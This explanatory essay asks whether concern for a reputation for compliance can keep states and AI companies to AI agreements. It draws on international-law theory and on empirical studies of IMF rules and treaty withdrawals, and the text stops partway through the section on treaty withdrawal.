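# Reputation for Compliance as a Lever in AI Agreements

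## What is a reputation for compliance, and how could it hold an AI agreement together?

A party's reputation for compliance is how reliably others expect it to keep its promises, based on how well it kept earlier ones. The idea comes from the study of international law, where it helps explain why governments keep most of their treaties most of the time, even though no world police force makes them do so and breaking a treaty is sometimes to their advantage. Part of the reason may be that after a government breaks its word, others turn down its next proposal or ask for stricter terms.

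Promises about advanced AI pose the puzzle afresh. Most of them are voluntary pledges, meaning public promises that no law or treaty obliges the party to keep, and few carry a penalty. The main ones so far:

- The 2023 White House commitments: eight promises to the US government, on which *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) later scored 16 companies.
- The 2024 Seoul commitments: promises that companies made at an AI summit in South Korea, chiefly to publish policies for handling severe risks.
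- Frontier safety frameworks: companies' published policies on how they test their most capable models for severe risks and what they do when they find them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have one, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites others from Amazon, Cohere, NAVER and G42.
- The 2026 White House accord: a one-page pact on controls and auditing that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed, and that President Trump called "morally binding", as Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reported.
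- The 2026 Paris Call: a declaration on AI safety and security whose signers, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral, promised shutdown mechanisms, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*.

### Keeping promises and being a good citizen

The legal scholar Andrew Guzman built a theory of compliance around reputation in his 2008 book *How International Law Works*. Brewster (2009), in *The limits of reputation on compliance*, quotes his definition of a state's compliance reputation as "judgments about an actor's past response to international legal obligations", which others use "to predict future compliance with such obligations". By this definition, a breach damages a state's reputation only if it helps others predict whether the state will keep future promises, however angry they are about the breach.

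Guzman distinguishes a reputation for compliance from a reputation as a good global citizen, and Brewster agrees with the distinction. A state can honour every treaty it signs and still look bad for refusing to join others, such as the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases or the charter of the International Criminal Court. A state can also break the law and still be thought to have acted rightly. When NATO bombed Serbia without authorisation from the UN Security Council, an independent commission called the action "illegal but legitimate". The same distinction applies to AI. A company that declines to sign the Paris Call cannot break it, so refusing does not damage the company's reputation for compliance, even if the public thinks worse of it for other reasons.

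Guzman argues that Bolivia, which is landlocked, cannot improve its reputation for compliance by promising to keep its ports open. *Reputational Capital and the International Criminal Court*, a reply on the international-law blog Opinio Juris, objects that most of the court's members are in Bolivia's position. Joining demands no sacrifice from them because they send no armies abroad, yet they gain credit for it, while the United States loses credit by staying out. The objection seems right about goodwill but less convincing about prediction, since a promise that is effortless to keep is no test of compliance. An AI company that pledges to go on doing what it already does may earn goodwill, but nobody learns from this how it would behave if keeping the pledge went against its interests.

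The praise for signing an agreement can even outweigh the damage from breaking it. Stephan, in *What Should We Ask Reputation to Do?*, describes a study by the legal scholar Oona Hathaway, who found that states with worse human rights records were more likely to sign human rights treaties. She suggested that states gain more from signing than they lose by not complying, because everyone sees a signature but compliance is hard to judge. Later research found a more complicated relationship. Still, her explanation is a reason to doubt that a signing ceremony for an AI pledge will put the signers' reputations at risk.

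### Reciprocity, retaliation and reputation

Thompson (2009), in *The rational enforcement of international law*, summarises Guzman's three reasons for a selfish state to comply. The state fears that if it breaks its commitments, others will stop cooperating in return (reciprocity) or punish it (retaliation). It also needs to look trustworthy to find partners later (reputation).

Some AI proposals rely on the first two. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes AI chips that could prove to outsiders that their owners follow agreed rules. In the simplest agreement it covers, the chips do not enforce the rules. States comply because they expect others to retaliate against a breach by other means, and probably to stop complying and submitting to checks themselves.

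Reciprocity fails where the breaker still enjoys the benefits of the agreement, or where the threat to retaliate is not believable. In Thompson's example, no government can credibly threaten to mistreat its own people because another government mistreats theirs. A safety agreement can have the same defect, because a state that answers a rival's reckless AI project with a reckless project of its own adds to the danger it was complaining about.

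Retaliation against a violator helps every state that benefits from the rule, but only the state that retaliates bears the burden, so each would rather leave it to another. Thompson calls this the sanctioners' dilemma and models it as a game between a violator, a powerful state that might punish it, and the other governments looking on. The powerful state punishes only if the breach hurts it more than punishing would. Punishing does it material harm, such as lost trade, and may also harm it politically if the onlookers see the punishment as bullying and oppose it. If they support the punishment, only the material harm remains. The violator anticipates this and gives way if it expects the punishment to hurt more than compliance would. Thompson thinks strong states with a large stake in the rules will have reason to punish more often than Guzman allows.

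In theory, reputation avoids the dilemma. A government can lower its opinion of a partner without giving anything up, and any number of governments can do so at once. According to Brewster, this is why Guzman expects reputation to work even in agreements with many members, where the other two reasons are weakest.

Reputational and linkage penalties are easy to confuse in practice. If a state breaks an AI agreement, for example, its neighbours might shut it out of a research programme. This is a reputational penalty if they do it because they no longer expect the state to keep the programme's rules, and a linkage penalty if they do it to force the state back into the AI agreement, whatever they believe about its reliability. The difference matters because, as Downs and Jones (2002) argue in *Reputation, Compliance, and International Law*, researchers who find states cooperating tend to credit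 reputation and then recommend more transparency, so that the whole community can see who complies. That transparency will not help if the states cooperated because they feared a direct response from the injured party.

### Why keep a promise that has gone bad?

This argument is older than Guzman's book. In *After Hegemony* (1984), Keohane asked why a government that cares only about its own interests would ever follow a rule against its "myopic self-interest", meaning its best option on one issue considered in isolation. He imagined a member of the GATT, the postwar trade agreement, whose manufacturers of nuts and bolts want import quotas that would break the rules. Taken alone, the quotas might still be worth having, but the government also wants foreign markets to open to its semiconductors, and it expects the breach to come up in those talks.

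Keohane did not think that specific punishments were enough to make governments comply. GATT members had by then used their right to retaliate only once, and ineffectively. He also thought that the fear of setting a bad precedent was a weak deterrent, because the harm is spread across all governments and a selfish one counts only its own small share. A bad reputation, by contrast, harms the government that broke the rule. Under uncertainty, governments choose their partners, and the terms they offer them, largely by judging who is willing and able to keep commitments. A government that wants good terms in future agreements therefore has a reason to keep its current ones "even when they turn out poorly".

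He said this incentive works only if the parties expect further dealings, monitor each other, and discount the promises of those who broke earlier ones. In a footnote he added, following another scholar, that conduct must not be secret and others must still be able to respond effectively. Secrecy also does harm before any breach. Governments whose decision-making is closed to outsiders find it harder to convince partners that they mean what they sign, so partners discount their promises from the start. AI developers who disclose little about their models may have a similar problem getting credit for their pledges.

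### The condition in numbers

The argument fits into a single line. What follows is an illustration with invented numbers. A party complies if

G ≤ d × s × L × δ/(1−δ)

Here G is what the party gains from the breach, d is the chance that others recognise it as a breach, s is the share of the party's relationships that react, L is what those relationships are worth per year, and δ is the weight the party gives to next year compared with this one. If the party loses L every year from next year on, the first loss counts as δL, the second as δ²L, and so on, for a total of L × δ/(1−δ). The right-hand side is the party's reputational stake, which is what it would lose through others trusting it less if it broke this promise.

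Let L = 20 and δ = 0.9. The multiplier is then 9, and the full loss is 180. Let the gain from breach be G = 100. If every partner reacts (s = 1) and the breach has an even chance of recognition (d = 0.5), the expected loss is 90, which is less than the gain, so the promise fails. At d = 0.6 the expected loss is 108 and the promise holds. If only half the partners react (s = 0.5), the expected loss at d = 0.6 falls to 54. Even if the breach were certain to be recognised (d = 1), the expected loss would be only 90, so better monitoring alone could not make the promise hold.

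In AI, d may be the hardest quantity to raise. Somebody has to see the conduct and then persuade others that it broke the promise, which is difficult when the promise is vague. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) argues that governments would do better to verify each other's compliance than to rely on goodwill. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists several problems with verification. Inspectors may find only ambiguous evidence. They may be unable to tell whether a cloud provider or its customer is to blame, or whether a company that broke the rules had its government's backing. If nobody can attribute the breach to the state, the state's reputation does not change.

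A company can also get out of a promise by openly cancelling or weakening it before acting against it. This is a withdrawal, whereas a breach is an act against a promise still in force. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) observes that AI companies revise their commitments unilaterally. A withdrawal may still reduce trust in them, but the audience has to decide whether changing a promise counts as breaking one.

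The value of s depends on what partners infer from a breach. Downs and Jones object that a breach gives partners reason to revise their expectations only about broadly similar agreements, which would make s small. Brewster raises another problem, for agreements that need every state to take part. Members of a climate treaty who expel a polluter make the climate worse, so they are more likely to offer it help or easier terms. AI safety agreements could face the same problem. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) describes the risks of frontier models, the most advanced ones, as "inherently global". If they are, the members of an AI agreement may most need the participation of the state they would most like to exclude.

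Brewster also objects to how Guzman handles the discount factor, δ. Guzman treats the state as one long-lived individual, but the decisions are made by governments that may be out of office in two years. In the illustration, a government that counts only the next two years sees a loss of 34.2 (18 plus 16.2), while the long-lived state would see a loss of 180. A newly elected president may care more about reputation than one facing re-election, and a dictator in trouble at home may hardly care.

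The formula also assumes that the loss lasts forever, but how long it lasts too depends on whom the audience blames. Brewster gives the example of the American detentions at Guantánamo Bay. If other governments attribute them to one administration's views, the next administration can repair the damage fairly easily. If they blame the electorate, repair takes several more moderate governments in a row. If they blame the powers that the constitution gives any president, the damage may be impossible to repair in the short term. But in that last case, a president has little reason to behave well for the sake of the country's reputation, because nothing he does will change it much.

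Views about AI differ most on the size of G. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race to build artificial superintelligence is so dangerous for everyone that no state would want to race if it had even limited trust that the others were holding back. In that case, G is close to zero or negative, and an agreement needs little enforcement. But for a government that believes it can win the race and keep the prize, G is enormous. Guzman concedes, in Thompson's account, that reputation is weak when important security interests are at stake, and that a wish to look tough can override a wish to look reliable. His own verdict is that compliance reputation puts "a thumb on the scale". Whether that is enough to hold an AI agreement together depends largely on what leaders believe about the race, which reputation can't settle.

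Brewster also objects that the theory in Guzman's book fits opposite outcomes and so explains neither, and this applies equally to the formula. In 2002 the United States raised steel tariffs in violation of trade law. Using Guzman's theory, one could say that this damaged American credibility on every kind of treaty for years, or that it mattered only for trade in politically sensitive goods. Unless somebody finds out how large d, s and L are, a believer in reputation can choose values afterwards to match whatever happened.

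### Audiences and what they can withhold

Understanding how a reputation for compliance could hold an AI agreement together starts with the audience, meaning those whose judgement matters to a party. They control that party's standing, its access to an arrangement and its terms within it.

A state's main audience is other governments, which can refuse it a treaty, a trade concession or an export licence. Allies can also hold back intelligence and military help. A body with the power to grant or refuse such access is a gatekeeper. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) discusses a proposal for a new gatekeeper, an international organisation that would certify states' compliance with AI standards. Certified states would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* mentions using export controls to keep AI hardware concentrated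 in cooperative states. Lenders and investors can withhold capital from a state, and researchers can decline joint projects. Voters can remove a government that breaks a popular promise, but they may just as readily remove one that keeps an unpopular promise.

A company answers to more varied groups. Investors can withhold money, customers can cancel contracts, skilled staff can leave, outside researchers can stop cooperating, and governments can deny licences or public contracts. Anthropic's lawyers evidently take some of these risks seriously. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's filing for a share sale in October 2026 lists the Pentagon and the reputation of its chief executive, Dario Amodei, among the risks to investors. Investors control very large sums. Basu reports that Anthropic was aiming at a valuation above $2 trillion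 and that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion in private funding.

But even if L is large, the audience may not react, or may react in a way that does not help enforce the promise. An investor may welcome a breach that gets a product out sooner, while staff may resign over it. After OpenAI dissolved its superalignment team, which worked on controlling future superhuman systems, in mid-2024, senior safety researchers left, and *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* notes that this set off no accountability mechanism. The paper also says that when one laboratory weakens its safety standards, the market rewards competitors for doing the same.

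Most of these people never observe the conduct directly. They depend on what Stephan calls intermediaries, such as journalists, campaign groups and courts, whose credibility affects how far they are believed. The French safety group CeSIA acted as an intermediary when it said that the Paris Call lacked teeth. Audiences also interpret the same report differently. Stephan's "splitters" draw a narrow lesson, perhaps that one manager behaved badly or that one source is unreliable, while "lumpers" judge the whole organisation good or bad. On his definition, the reaction that counts is the one the party expects, when it makes its decision, from the people it will deal with later. A company that expects its customers to be splitters, and its investors not to read the report at all, will estimate its reputational stake at close to zero.

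## Does breaking one agreement damage a state's standing in other fields?

Scholars of international law disagree about spillover, the effect of a breach in one field on trust in another, and so about whether governments behave more like Stephan's splitters or his lumpers. If a state that breaks an AI safety agreement also loses trust on trade and defence, it risks much of its reputation on even a small AI promise. If it loses trust only on AI, it risks only what future AI agreements are worth to it.

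The traditional view is that a state has one reputation, which any breach damages everywhere. Downs and Jones found no detailed justification for this view, so they considered two possible ones. The first is that reliability is part of a state's character, but then a state should be about equally reliable in all its agreements, and states aren't. The second is that reliability is a strategy, and a state chooses to be more dependable in some fields than in others. That fits the record better, but other governments would notice the difference and deal with the state field by field, so it would have several reputations "whether it likes it or not".

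They compare this to hiring a teenager who claims to be an expert programmer and turns out to be hopeless at it. If he has just moved to the neighbourhood, you might also drop your plan to pay him to look after your house. If you have known him since he was small and he has always worked faithfully, you conclude only that he overrates his programming, and you still let him look after the house.

### When one breach predicts another

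States sometimes break treaties they meant to keep. Downs and Jones attribute this to changes in the burden of compliance after signing. They borrow a list of causes from the legal scholars Abram and Antonia Chayes: ambiguous wording, a government's inability to do what it promised, and social or economic changes that the treaty did not anticipate. These causes affect some states and agreements more than others. Policing the trade in endangered species is much harder for the United States, with its size and border traffic, than for Switzerland. A mild recession might make a state late with its loan repayments without changing how it regulates pesticides.

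A government keeps an agreement as long as the benefits outweigh the burdens. A breach therefore gives partners reason to lower their trust only in agreements whose burdens come from similar sources and which the violator values no more than the one it broke.

Suppose a state has two agreements, worth 10 and 50 to it, whose compliance costs have the same source. Both costs rise by 20. The state breaks the first agreement, which would now leave it 10 worse off, and keeps the second, which still yields 30. Partners in the second agreement learn little from the breach, because the rise was well below 50. But if the state had broken the second agreement, they could infer that the cost had risen past 50 and that the state would break the first one too.

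To illustrate the asymmetry with invented probabilities, suppose partners think the state is equally likely to be steady or volatile. A steady state has a cost rise of 20 in one year out of five and no rise in the others. A volatile state has a rise of 20 equally often, and also a rise of 60 in another year out of five. Before any breach, partners put the yearly chance of a breach at 30% for the small agreement and 10% for the large one. If the state then breaks only the small agreement, the rise must have been 20, which is equally likely for both kinds of state, so neither estimate changes. If it breaks the large one, it must be volatile, and the estimates for future years go up to 40% and 20%. In both cases, the estimate for an agreement that depends on an unrelated cost stays the same.

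Downs and Jones see this pattern in American conduct. UN officials planned around the United States' record of falling behind on its dues, while NATO officials planned around its record of paying its bills there. The NATO allies acted together against Slobodan Milošević's Yugoslavia while they were quarrelling over the sale of bananas. When a few Haitian security men turned away American troops at Port-au-Prince, a US policymaker reportedly called it a blow to American credibility. Downs and Jones doubt that he then advised his superiors to reassure Germany about its defence, because no German official would have thought that Washington valued its commitments in Haiti and Germany equally.

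These cases illustrate the theory but are weak tests of it, because the allies had their own strong reasons to keep cooperating. Their trust could have fallen a little without anyone noticing.

States could agree to punish violators much more harshly by abandoning a treaty forever after a single breach, which game theorists call the grim strategy, but that threat is hard to believe. Downs and Jones imagine oil producers who have agreed to limit output. One overproduces because it needs money to put down a rebellion, and the others respond by abandoning the limits. Later, the violator's president points out that everyone is losing money and proposes restoring the limits, and the others would be foolish to refuse.

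Downs and Jones prefer the simpler explanation that penalties are mild because members want some slack for themselves. Many governments accepted weak enforcement of the GATT because they expected to want a temporary tariff when unemployment rose. Treating a state as equally unreliable in every field would also be wasteful, because both sides would lose agreements that still worked.

In trade deals, alliances and other agreements whose benefits members can withhold, the condition about value means that reputation best protects powerful states, which need it least. Governments usually value their relationships with powerful states most. If a state breaks a promise to a powerful partner, its smaller partners have reason to worry, but powerful partners have little reason to worry about a promise broken to a small one. Small and developing states may also suffer more from their own breaches. Downs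 and Jones (2004), in *Reputation, compliance and development*, describe reputation as more often harming than helping developing states, whose compliance records are generally poorer.

The two authors expect spillover to be widest from trade and security agreements, because a recession or a major security crisis disturbs many kinds of agreement at once. They expect less from environmental and human rights treaties, though they admit that little is known about which agreements tend to be disturbed together. *Damaged Relations* (Schmidt 2023) similarly found that withdrawing from an agreement affected cooperation in other fields more when the withdrawal had larger material consequences.

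### Distrust or coercion?

States sometimes answer a breach in one field with measures in another. For example, they imposed sanctions on Iraq for violating its agreement with the UN on weapons inspections. Downs and Jones count this as a linkage penalty. But the governments imposed the sanctions to change Iraq's behaviour, not because they worried that a country that obstructs inspectors would also default on its loans. They had the same aim when they imposed sanctions on South Africa in the last years of apartheid, although that dispute was not about a treaty.

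Downs and Jones suggest distinguishing a reputational penalty from a linkage penalty by looking at where partners cut cooperation. Partners who have lost trust protect themselves by pulling back where another breach would hurt them most, while partners who want to coerce the violator pull back where it will hurt the violator most.

The number of states that respond to a breach, and the number of fields in which they respond, are also evidence of how far the damage spreads. The United States periodically threatened to oppose China's entry into the World Trade Organization because of its human rights record. It did not threaten at the same time to keep China out of environmental or arms agreements, and most other states threatened nothing. If they had all concluded that China could not be trusted, many of them would probably have pulled back in many fields.

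The test would work for some responses to an AI breach. Suppose a state secretly trains a model it had promised not to train. Its partners would be protecting themselves if they stopped telling its laboratories about weaknesses in the partners' own systems, but applying pressure if they put a tariff on its wine.

But the most likely response may be to stop selling the violator advanced chips, and the test fails in that case. Chips may be what the violator wants most, and they would also make its next breach most dangerous, so a partner would withhold them whether it distrusted the violator or wanted to coerce it. How the ban ends might be more informative. A partner that wanted to force a return to compliance could lift the ban once the violator complied, while one that had lost trust would probably want to see some years of good conduct first.

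### Guzman's ripples

Guzman has replied to the argument about separate reputations in two ways. His earlier reply, *Reputation and International Law* (Guzman 2006), is an essay against Jack Goldsmith and Eric Posner, two legal scholars who had used the argument to question whether reputation supports treaties with many members. Guzman points out that separate reputations make some promises stronger. If only American conduct on trade affects America's reputation on trade, each trade decision affects that reputation more than it would if conduct in every field counted. A government that hopes for many more trade deals then has a strong reason to comply with the ones it has. The reason is weaker in environmental policy, where he supposes the United States has less interest in future agreements.

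This seems right, but it is not very reassuring for AI safety. A separate reputation for keeping AI agreements is worth protecting only if a government wants more of them in future, and a government that thinks they mainly slow down its own laboratories may not want more.

The same essay explains why some breaches do no damage. In Guzman's model, observers expect a state with a good reputation to resist a larger temptation than a state with a bad one, and they change their minds about a state only when its conduct surprises them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that they expect a reliable state to resist any gain up to 40 and an unreliable one to resist only up to 15. A state with a good reputation damages it by breaking its word for a gain of 30, but not for a gain of 60, because nobody expected it to resist that much. Guzman's own example of a breach that does no damage is a state that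 neglects an environmental treaty because a civil war has made parts of the country unsafe for its officials.

This is a problem for AI agreements, because the more widely governments believe that winning the race to advanced AI is worth almost anything, the less any one government's reputation would suffer if it raced.

Guzman's second reply, in his 2008 book, is that distrust does spread to other fields, but is weaker in fields less related to the broken agreement. Brewster quotes his comparison with ripples on a lake, in which the consequences "are greatest at the point of impact". By her account, he reasons that a state that breaks one obligation probably cares less about the future than others had thought. In the compliance condition, this means a lower δ, the weight a party gives to next year, and δ matters for every agreement the state has.

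Even a weak reaction in other fields could matter a great deal, because fields differ so much in size. Suppose cooperation on AI is worth 20 a year to a state and trade is worth 1,000. If partners respond to a breach by withdrawing half of the AI cooperation, the state loses 10 a year. If they also withdraw 1% of the trade, it loses another 10. Guzman's argument therefore requires only a slight reaction from trade partners, but Downs and Jones think those partners mostly have no reason to react at all.

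Downs and Jones concede, in Guzman's favor, that governments may not be able to make the fine distinctions their theory requires. Governments would have to track how reliable each partner is in each agreement, what the agreement is worth to that partner, and which costs it shares with others. A busy foreign ministry might well rely on a general impression instead, and then spillover would be wider than their theory implies.

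### Brewster's objections

Brewster doubts that a breach reveals a state's general attitude to the future. A treaty is a policy as well as a promise, and a government may break it because it no longer wants the policy. For example, a newly elected Green Party government might break a trade agreement that restricts environmental regulation, yet be more likely than its predecessor to keep environmental treaties. Its partners would be mistaken to trust it less in every field.

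Her example of Guantánamo suggested that a new government can easily repair the damage if others expect it to act differently. Blandford (2011), in *Reputational Costs Beyond Treaty Exclusion*, doubts that they usually will, at least on security. In the states that Western governments found most threatening, including China, Iran, North Korea and Russia, the real decision-makers had stayed much the same for a long time. Foreigners also find it hard to see inside another government, so they will rarely revise their opinion of a state after a change of leader without strong new evidence of compliance. He also cites a finding from social psychology, drawn from the political scientist Jonathan Mercer, that people tend to attribute a rival's bad behaviour to its character and its good behaviour to circumstances, so a government that breaks a promise for a special reason cannot count on its rivals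 to recognise that reason.

Both views could be right about different states. If an American administration broke an AI agreement, its successor might have little reputational damage to repair, while the Chinese leadership would probably find it harder to recover its reputation after a breach.

Brewster's objection about short-lived governments also applies to political parties. Parties outlast their leaders, but they also have to win elections, which gives them a reason to focus on the short term. Leaders who stay in office for a long time may not have planned to. Gerhard Schröder was German chancellor from 1998 to 2005, but most commentators expected him to lose the 2002 election, and he may have expected to lose too.

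Phelan (2009) takes the objection further in *State Reputation as a Public Good*, arguing that a good national reputation benefits many groups within a country, whether or not they helped to maintain it, so each would rather the others made the sacrifices. Phelan concludes that states will not generally keep costly promises for the sake of reputation unless the gains go reliably to particular groups or domestic politics can make every group contribute. AI companies would presumably lobby against having to give up a profitable model so that their country's farmers could get better trade terms.

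In *Unpacking the State's Reputation*, Brewster (2009) objects that the theory fits any outcome, and so calls reputation an error term, the part of a calculation that covers whatever the rest does not explain.

Downs and Jones are open to the same complaint, since an analyst can decide afterward that two agreements had similar costs or that the violator valued one of them less. But evidence could contradict their claim that if two agreements face the same costs, a state should never break the one it values more while keeping the other. To test this claim or Guzman's ripples, researchers would have to say before looking at the results which agreements are close to each other and how much the state values each.

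### When the others need the violator

Guzman is hopeful about agreements with many members, including those that provide public goods, benefits that nobody can be kept from enjoying, such as a stable climate. Brewster objects that excluding a violator from such an agreement defeats its purpose.

She was writing in 2009, early in the Kyoto Protocol's first commitment period, before any state could have missed its target. She expected that if some did, the others would not exclude them from later environmental treaties or make it harder for them to rejoin. Threats to exclude states from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty are self-defeating in the same way. Concern for reputation could even lead a government to refuse to sign a treaty it might fail to keep, or to insist on weaker terms.

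A believable threat would therefore have to come from another field, where the members can do without the violator. But Downs and Jones expect a breach of an environmental treaty to have little effect on a state's reputation in other fields. If they are right, public-goods agreements get less spillover than other agreements, even though they depend on it most. Brewster suspects that reciprocity and retaliation, despite their defects, may enforce such agreements better than reputation does.

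### Three hypothetical AI breaches

These theories lead to different predictions about AI agreements. The predictions below are inferences from the scholars' arguments, and the three breaches are hypothetical.

Suppose thirty states agree not to train models above a certain size without outside inspection, and one of them secretly does. On Downs and Jones's account, what its partners should infer depends on why it did so. If it was afraid of falling behind a rival, they should also doubt its promises on military AI and chip exports, where the same fear applies, but they have no reason to doubt its word on fishing quotas. They should doubt its other AI promises most if it valued the broken agreement highly, and they learn little from the breach if it had signed mainly for show.

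Guzman would expect a state that breaks an AI agreement to lose the most trust on AI safety, less on arms control, and a little on ordinary trade. Brewster would expect the reaction to depend on whether the leaders who broke the agreement are still in power and why they broke it. She would also expect the other members to want the violator back under inspection. They might first offer it looser limits or help with the costs, which would not look like a penalty.

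A broken chip-trade deal should be easier to punish. If a state buys advanced chips and passes them on to a third country after promising not to, the seller can stop supplying it. Cutting off the buyer also protects the seller, so Brewster's worry about self-defeating exclusion doesn't apply. Guzman would expect the buyer to have a large reputational stake if it hopes for more such deals. Downs and Jones would agree, and would add that the buyer's other suppliers have the most reason to worry if the broken deal was one of the buyer's most valuable.

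How far distrust spreads would again depend on the reason for the breach. If the buyer acted out of a new friendship with the third country, Brewster would expect more breaches in that country's favour, but not necessarily any elsewhere. If the buyer resold the chips because a recession left it needing cash, Downs and Jones would expect some strain on agreements in other fields. Brewster is more doubtful. In an example of hers that Blandford cites, a recession creates pressure to break trade agreements but probably makes a state no more likely to abandon a military alliance.

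In the third breach, a state has publicly promised that humans will control every decision to launch a nuclear weapon, and its rivals discover that it has handed part of that decision to software. Guzman would expect reputation to have little influence on this choice, as on other national security matters. For Downs and Jones, breaking a pledge that brought the state few benefits is weak evidence about whether it will honor its alliances, although a security crisis that made it break the pledge could also endanger its other agreements.

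Blandford would expect the strongest reaction. He argues that breaking a written security commitment makes a state look dangerous as well as unreliable. In his historical cases, rivals responded by arming themselves, forming alliances against the violator and refusing informal cooperation such as the use of bases or support in UN votes. Most of this harms the violator but is not strictly a reputational penalty, since a rival that arms itself is guarding against an attack rather than another broken promise. His theory is about violations of international law, however, which he thinks alarm other states because everybody can see what the law forbids. The limits set by a voluntary pledge are less clear, and rivals might disagree about whether the state had broken it. If they did react as he expects, some would probably automate more of their own weapons.

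## What happened to states that broke or left agreements outside AI?

Most scholars in the spillover debate argue from examples, but political scientists have also tested parts of the theory on large datasets about currency rules, alliances and treaty withdrawals. Their results suggest that other states do penalize a state for breaking or leaving an agreement, and that most of the penalties come from the states directly affected.

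One rule of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) is among the most closely studied, partly because the IMF publishes data that researchers can use to tell who broke it. Under Article VIII of the IMF's founding treaty, a member promises not to restrict payments for imports, interest and other current bills from abroad. Members can delay this promise indefinitely, but they can never take it back. Governments that run short of foreign currency are tempted to break it. The IMF gives no direct reward for making the promise, and it rarely punishes violators, because members that vote for a punishment may worry about receiving one later.

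In *International Law and State Behavior*, Simmons (2000) argued that governments keep a promise not to restrict payments because they want investors and traders to trust them. She studied 133 countries between 1967 and 1997, controlling for trade shocks, growth, reserves and the time since a country last restricted payments. A country that had not signed had an estimated 87% chance of restricting payments in a given year, compared with 69% for an otherwise identical signatory. The gap was wider, at about 27 percentage points, for countries that had lifted their last restrictions two years earlier. After five years without restrictions, the estimates fell to 5.8% and 3.5%, so there were few restrictions left for the treaty to prevent.

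Some of Simmons's other results also suggest that reputation mattered. Signatories broke the rule much more often when their neighbours were breaking it. She had expected this, because investors learn little about one government when a whole region is in trouble, and they can't easily punish everyone. Governments with a strong record of respecting the law at home broke the rule less often, and democracy made no difference once she controlled for that record.

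But Simmons did not measure what violators lost. She inferred from governments' compliance that they feared a penalty, and a law-abiding government might comply for other reasons. She also counted every restriction by a signatory as a violation, although temporary restrictions are legal if the IMF's board approves them. It was therefore not always clear who had broken the rule, even in a field with unusually good records. The promise also did not always prevent restrictions. The Dominican Republic had made it before the data begin, and restricted payments in all 31 years.

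### Do treaties change states, or do reliable states sign them?

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) argued that states often comply with treaties because they write treaties that ask for little more than they would have done anyway. If so, selection bias makes a high compliance rate weak evidence that promises restrain states.

Suppose signing Article VIII has no effect on whether a country restricts payments. Of 100 countries, 50 have governments that favour open markets, and these countries restrict payments in 20% of years. The other 50 restrict payments in 80% of years. If 40 countries from the first group and 10 from the second sign, the signatories restrict payments in 32% of years and the non-signatories in 68%. A researcher who can't observe what governments favour would wrongly attribute this difference of 36 percentage points to the treaty.

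von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, reanalysed Simmons's data and found signs of this. Among countries that went on to sign, the share restricting payments fell from 70% to 31%, starting about four years before they signed. In those last four years they already behaved like signatories.

Von Stein's statistical model estimates the decisions to sign and to restrict payments together, because unmeasured factors can influence both. A government that has converted to free-market economics, for instance, may be keen to sign and reluctant to restrict payments, and an ordinary comparison would attribute the effect of that conversion to the treaty. Among signatories, she estimated a correlation of −0.53 between the unmeasured influences on signing and those on restricting. After accounting for this, she found that signing made a country 13 percentage points less likely to restrict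 payments in its first year of openness and had almost no effect after that.

Von Stein suggested that the treaty works as a screen. The IMF generally did not press members to sign until they had removed most of their restrictions, so markets could tell from a signature which governments were already reliable. She doubted that governments had opened up before signing to earn a good name afterwards, because countries restricted payments more in later years than in the year they signed, and because eventual signatories behaved differently from other countries long before they signed.

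Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a treaty can both screen governments and restrain them. A government that signs in good faith may later face a crisis it didn't foresee, and because it has staked its reputation, it will try harder than others to avoid restrictions. Simmons and Hopkins also found a flaw in von Stein's model. One of its variables marks the years after a country has signed, so it perfectly predicts that the country is a signatory, and this type of model can't give reliable estimates with such a variable. When they reran the model without the correction for selection, her estimate rose only from 13 points to about 16. Most of the gap between her result and the original 27 came from other choices, especially how each study accounted for the time since a country's last restrictions.

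The researchers then tried to match 66 countries that signed during the period with countries that had nearly the same history over the previous four years but did not sign. They matched on earlier restrictions, economic conditions and signs of a will to liberalise, such as open capital markets and GATT membership. Between 42 and 47 signatories had a good match, depending on how the researchers filled in missing data. In the year after signing, signatories were 24.2 percentage points less likely to restrict payments than their matches.

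This estimate is closer to Simmons's original figure than to von Stein's, but its 95% confidence interval runs from 3.9 to 43.1 points, which includes both. Matching also cannot rule out unmeasured differences between signers and non-signers. Signing Article VIII probably did restrain some governments for a year or two, but how much is still uncertain. The same doubt applies to AI pledges. If companies that sign one behave better than those that don't, they may already have been more careful before signing.

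### Lenders and allies

When a state defaults on its debt, the people it harms include those it will want to borrow from next. *Compliance and Contestation* (Morse and Pratt, 2019) lists Michael Tomz's 2007 work on sovereign loans among the studies that support the reputational explanation of compliance. Downs and Jones cite a case from the 1840s, when foreign creditors of several American states could not seek redress in the federal courts, yet the states agreed to repay them. The economist William English attributes this largely to the effect the states expected on their reputations.

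Alex Weisiger and Keren Yarhi-Milo's War on the Rocks article *What American Credibility Myth?* summarises research finding that countries that honour their alliances attract more partners and get better terms than those that break their word. But partners may not weigh all of a state's past conduct equally. Schmidt reports that Mark Crescenzi and colleagues argued in 2012 that a government judges a potential ally by how that ally treated states with foreign policies like the government's own.

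In all these cases the loss is in the same field as the breach. Defaulters have trouble borrowing, and unreliable allies have trouble finding allies. Downs and Jones's theory of separate reputations predicts this pattern, but the pattern is not evidence against Guzman's claim that the damage ripples into other fields, because a study of lenders cannot detect a loss of trust among allies. Selection is also a problem here, because a rich and stable state may find it easier both to keep its promises and to attract partners. Some of its good terms may therefore have nothing to do with its record.

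### What leaving a treaty costs

Testing for spillover requires following a state across many fields at once. Schmidt did this using the United Nations' public register of treaties, which covers 2,579 multilateral treaties and 74,255 ratifications between 1945 and 2010. States unilaterally left a treaty 572 times while others stayed in. Schmidt focused on the 222 cases in which no other state had left first, since one exit makes others more likely. These cases are withdrawals, not breaches, and the timing of all but two followed the treaty's own rules for leaving.

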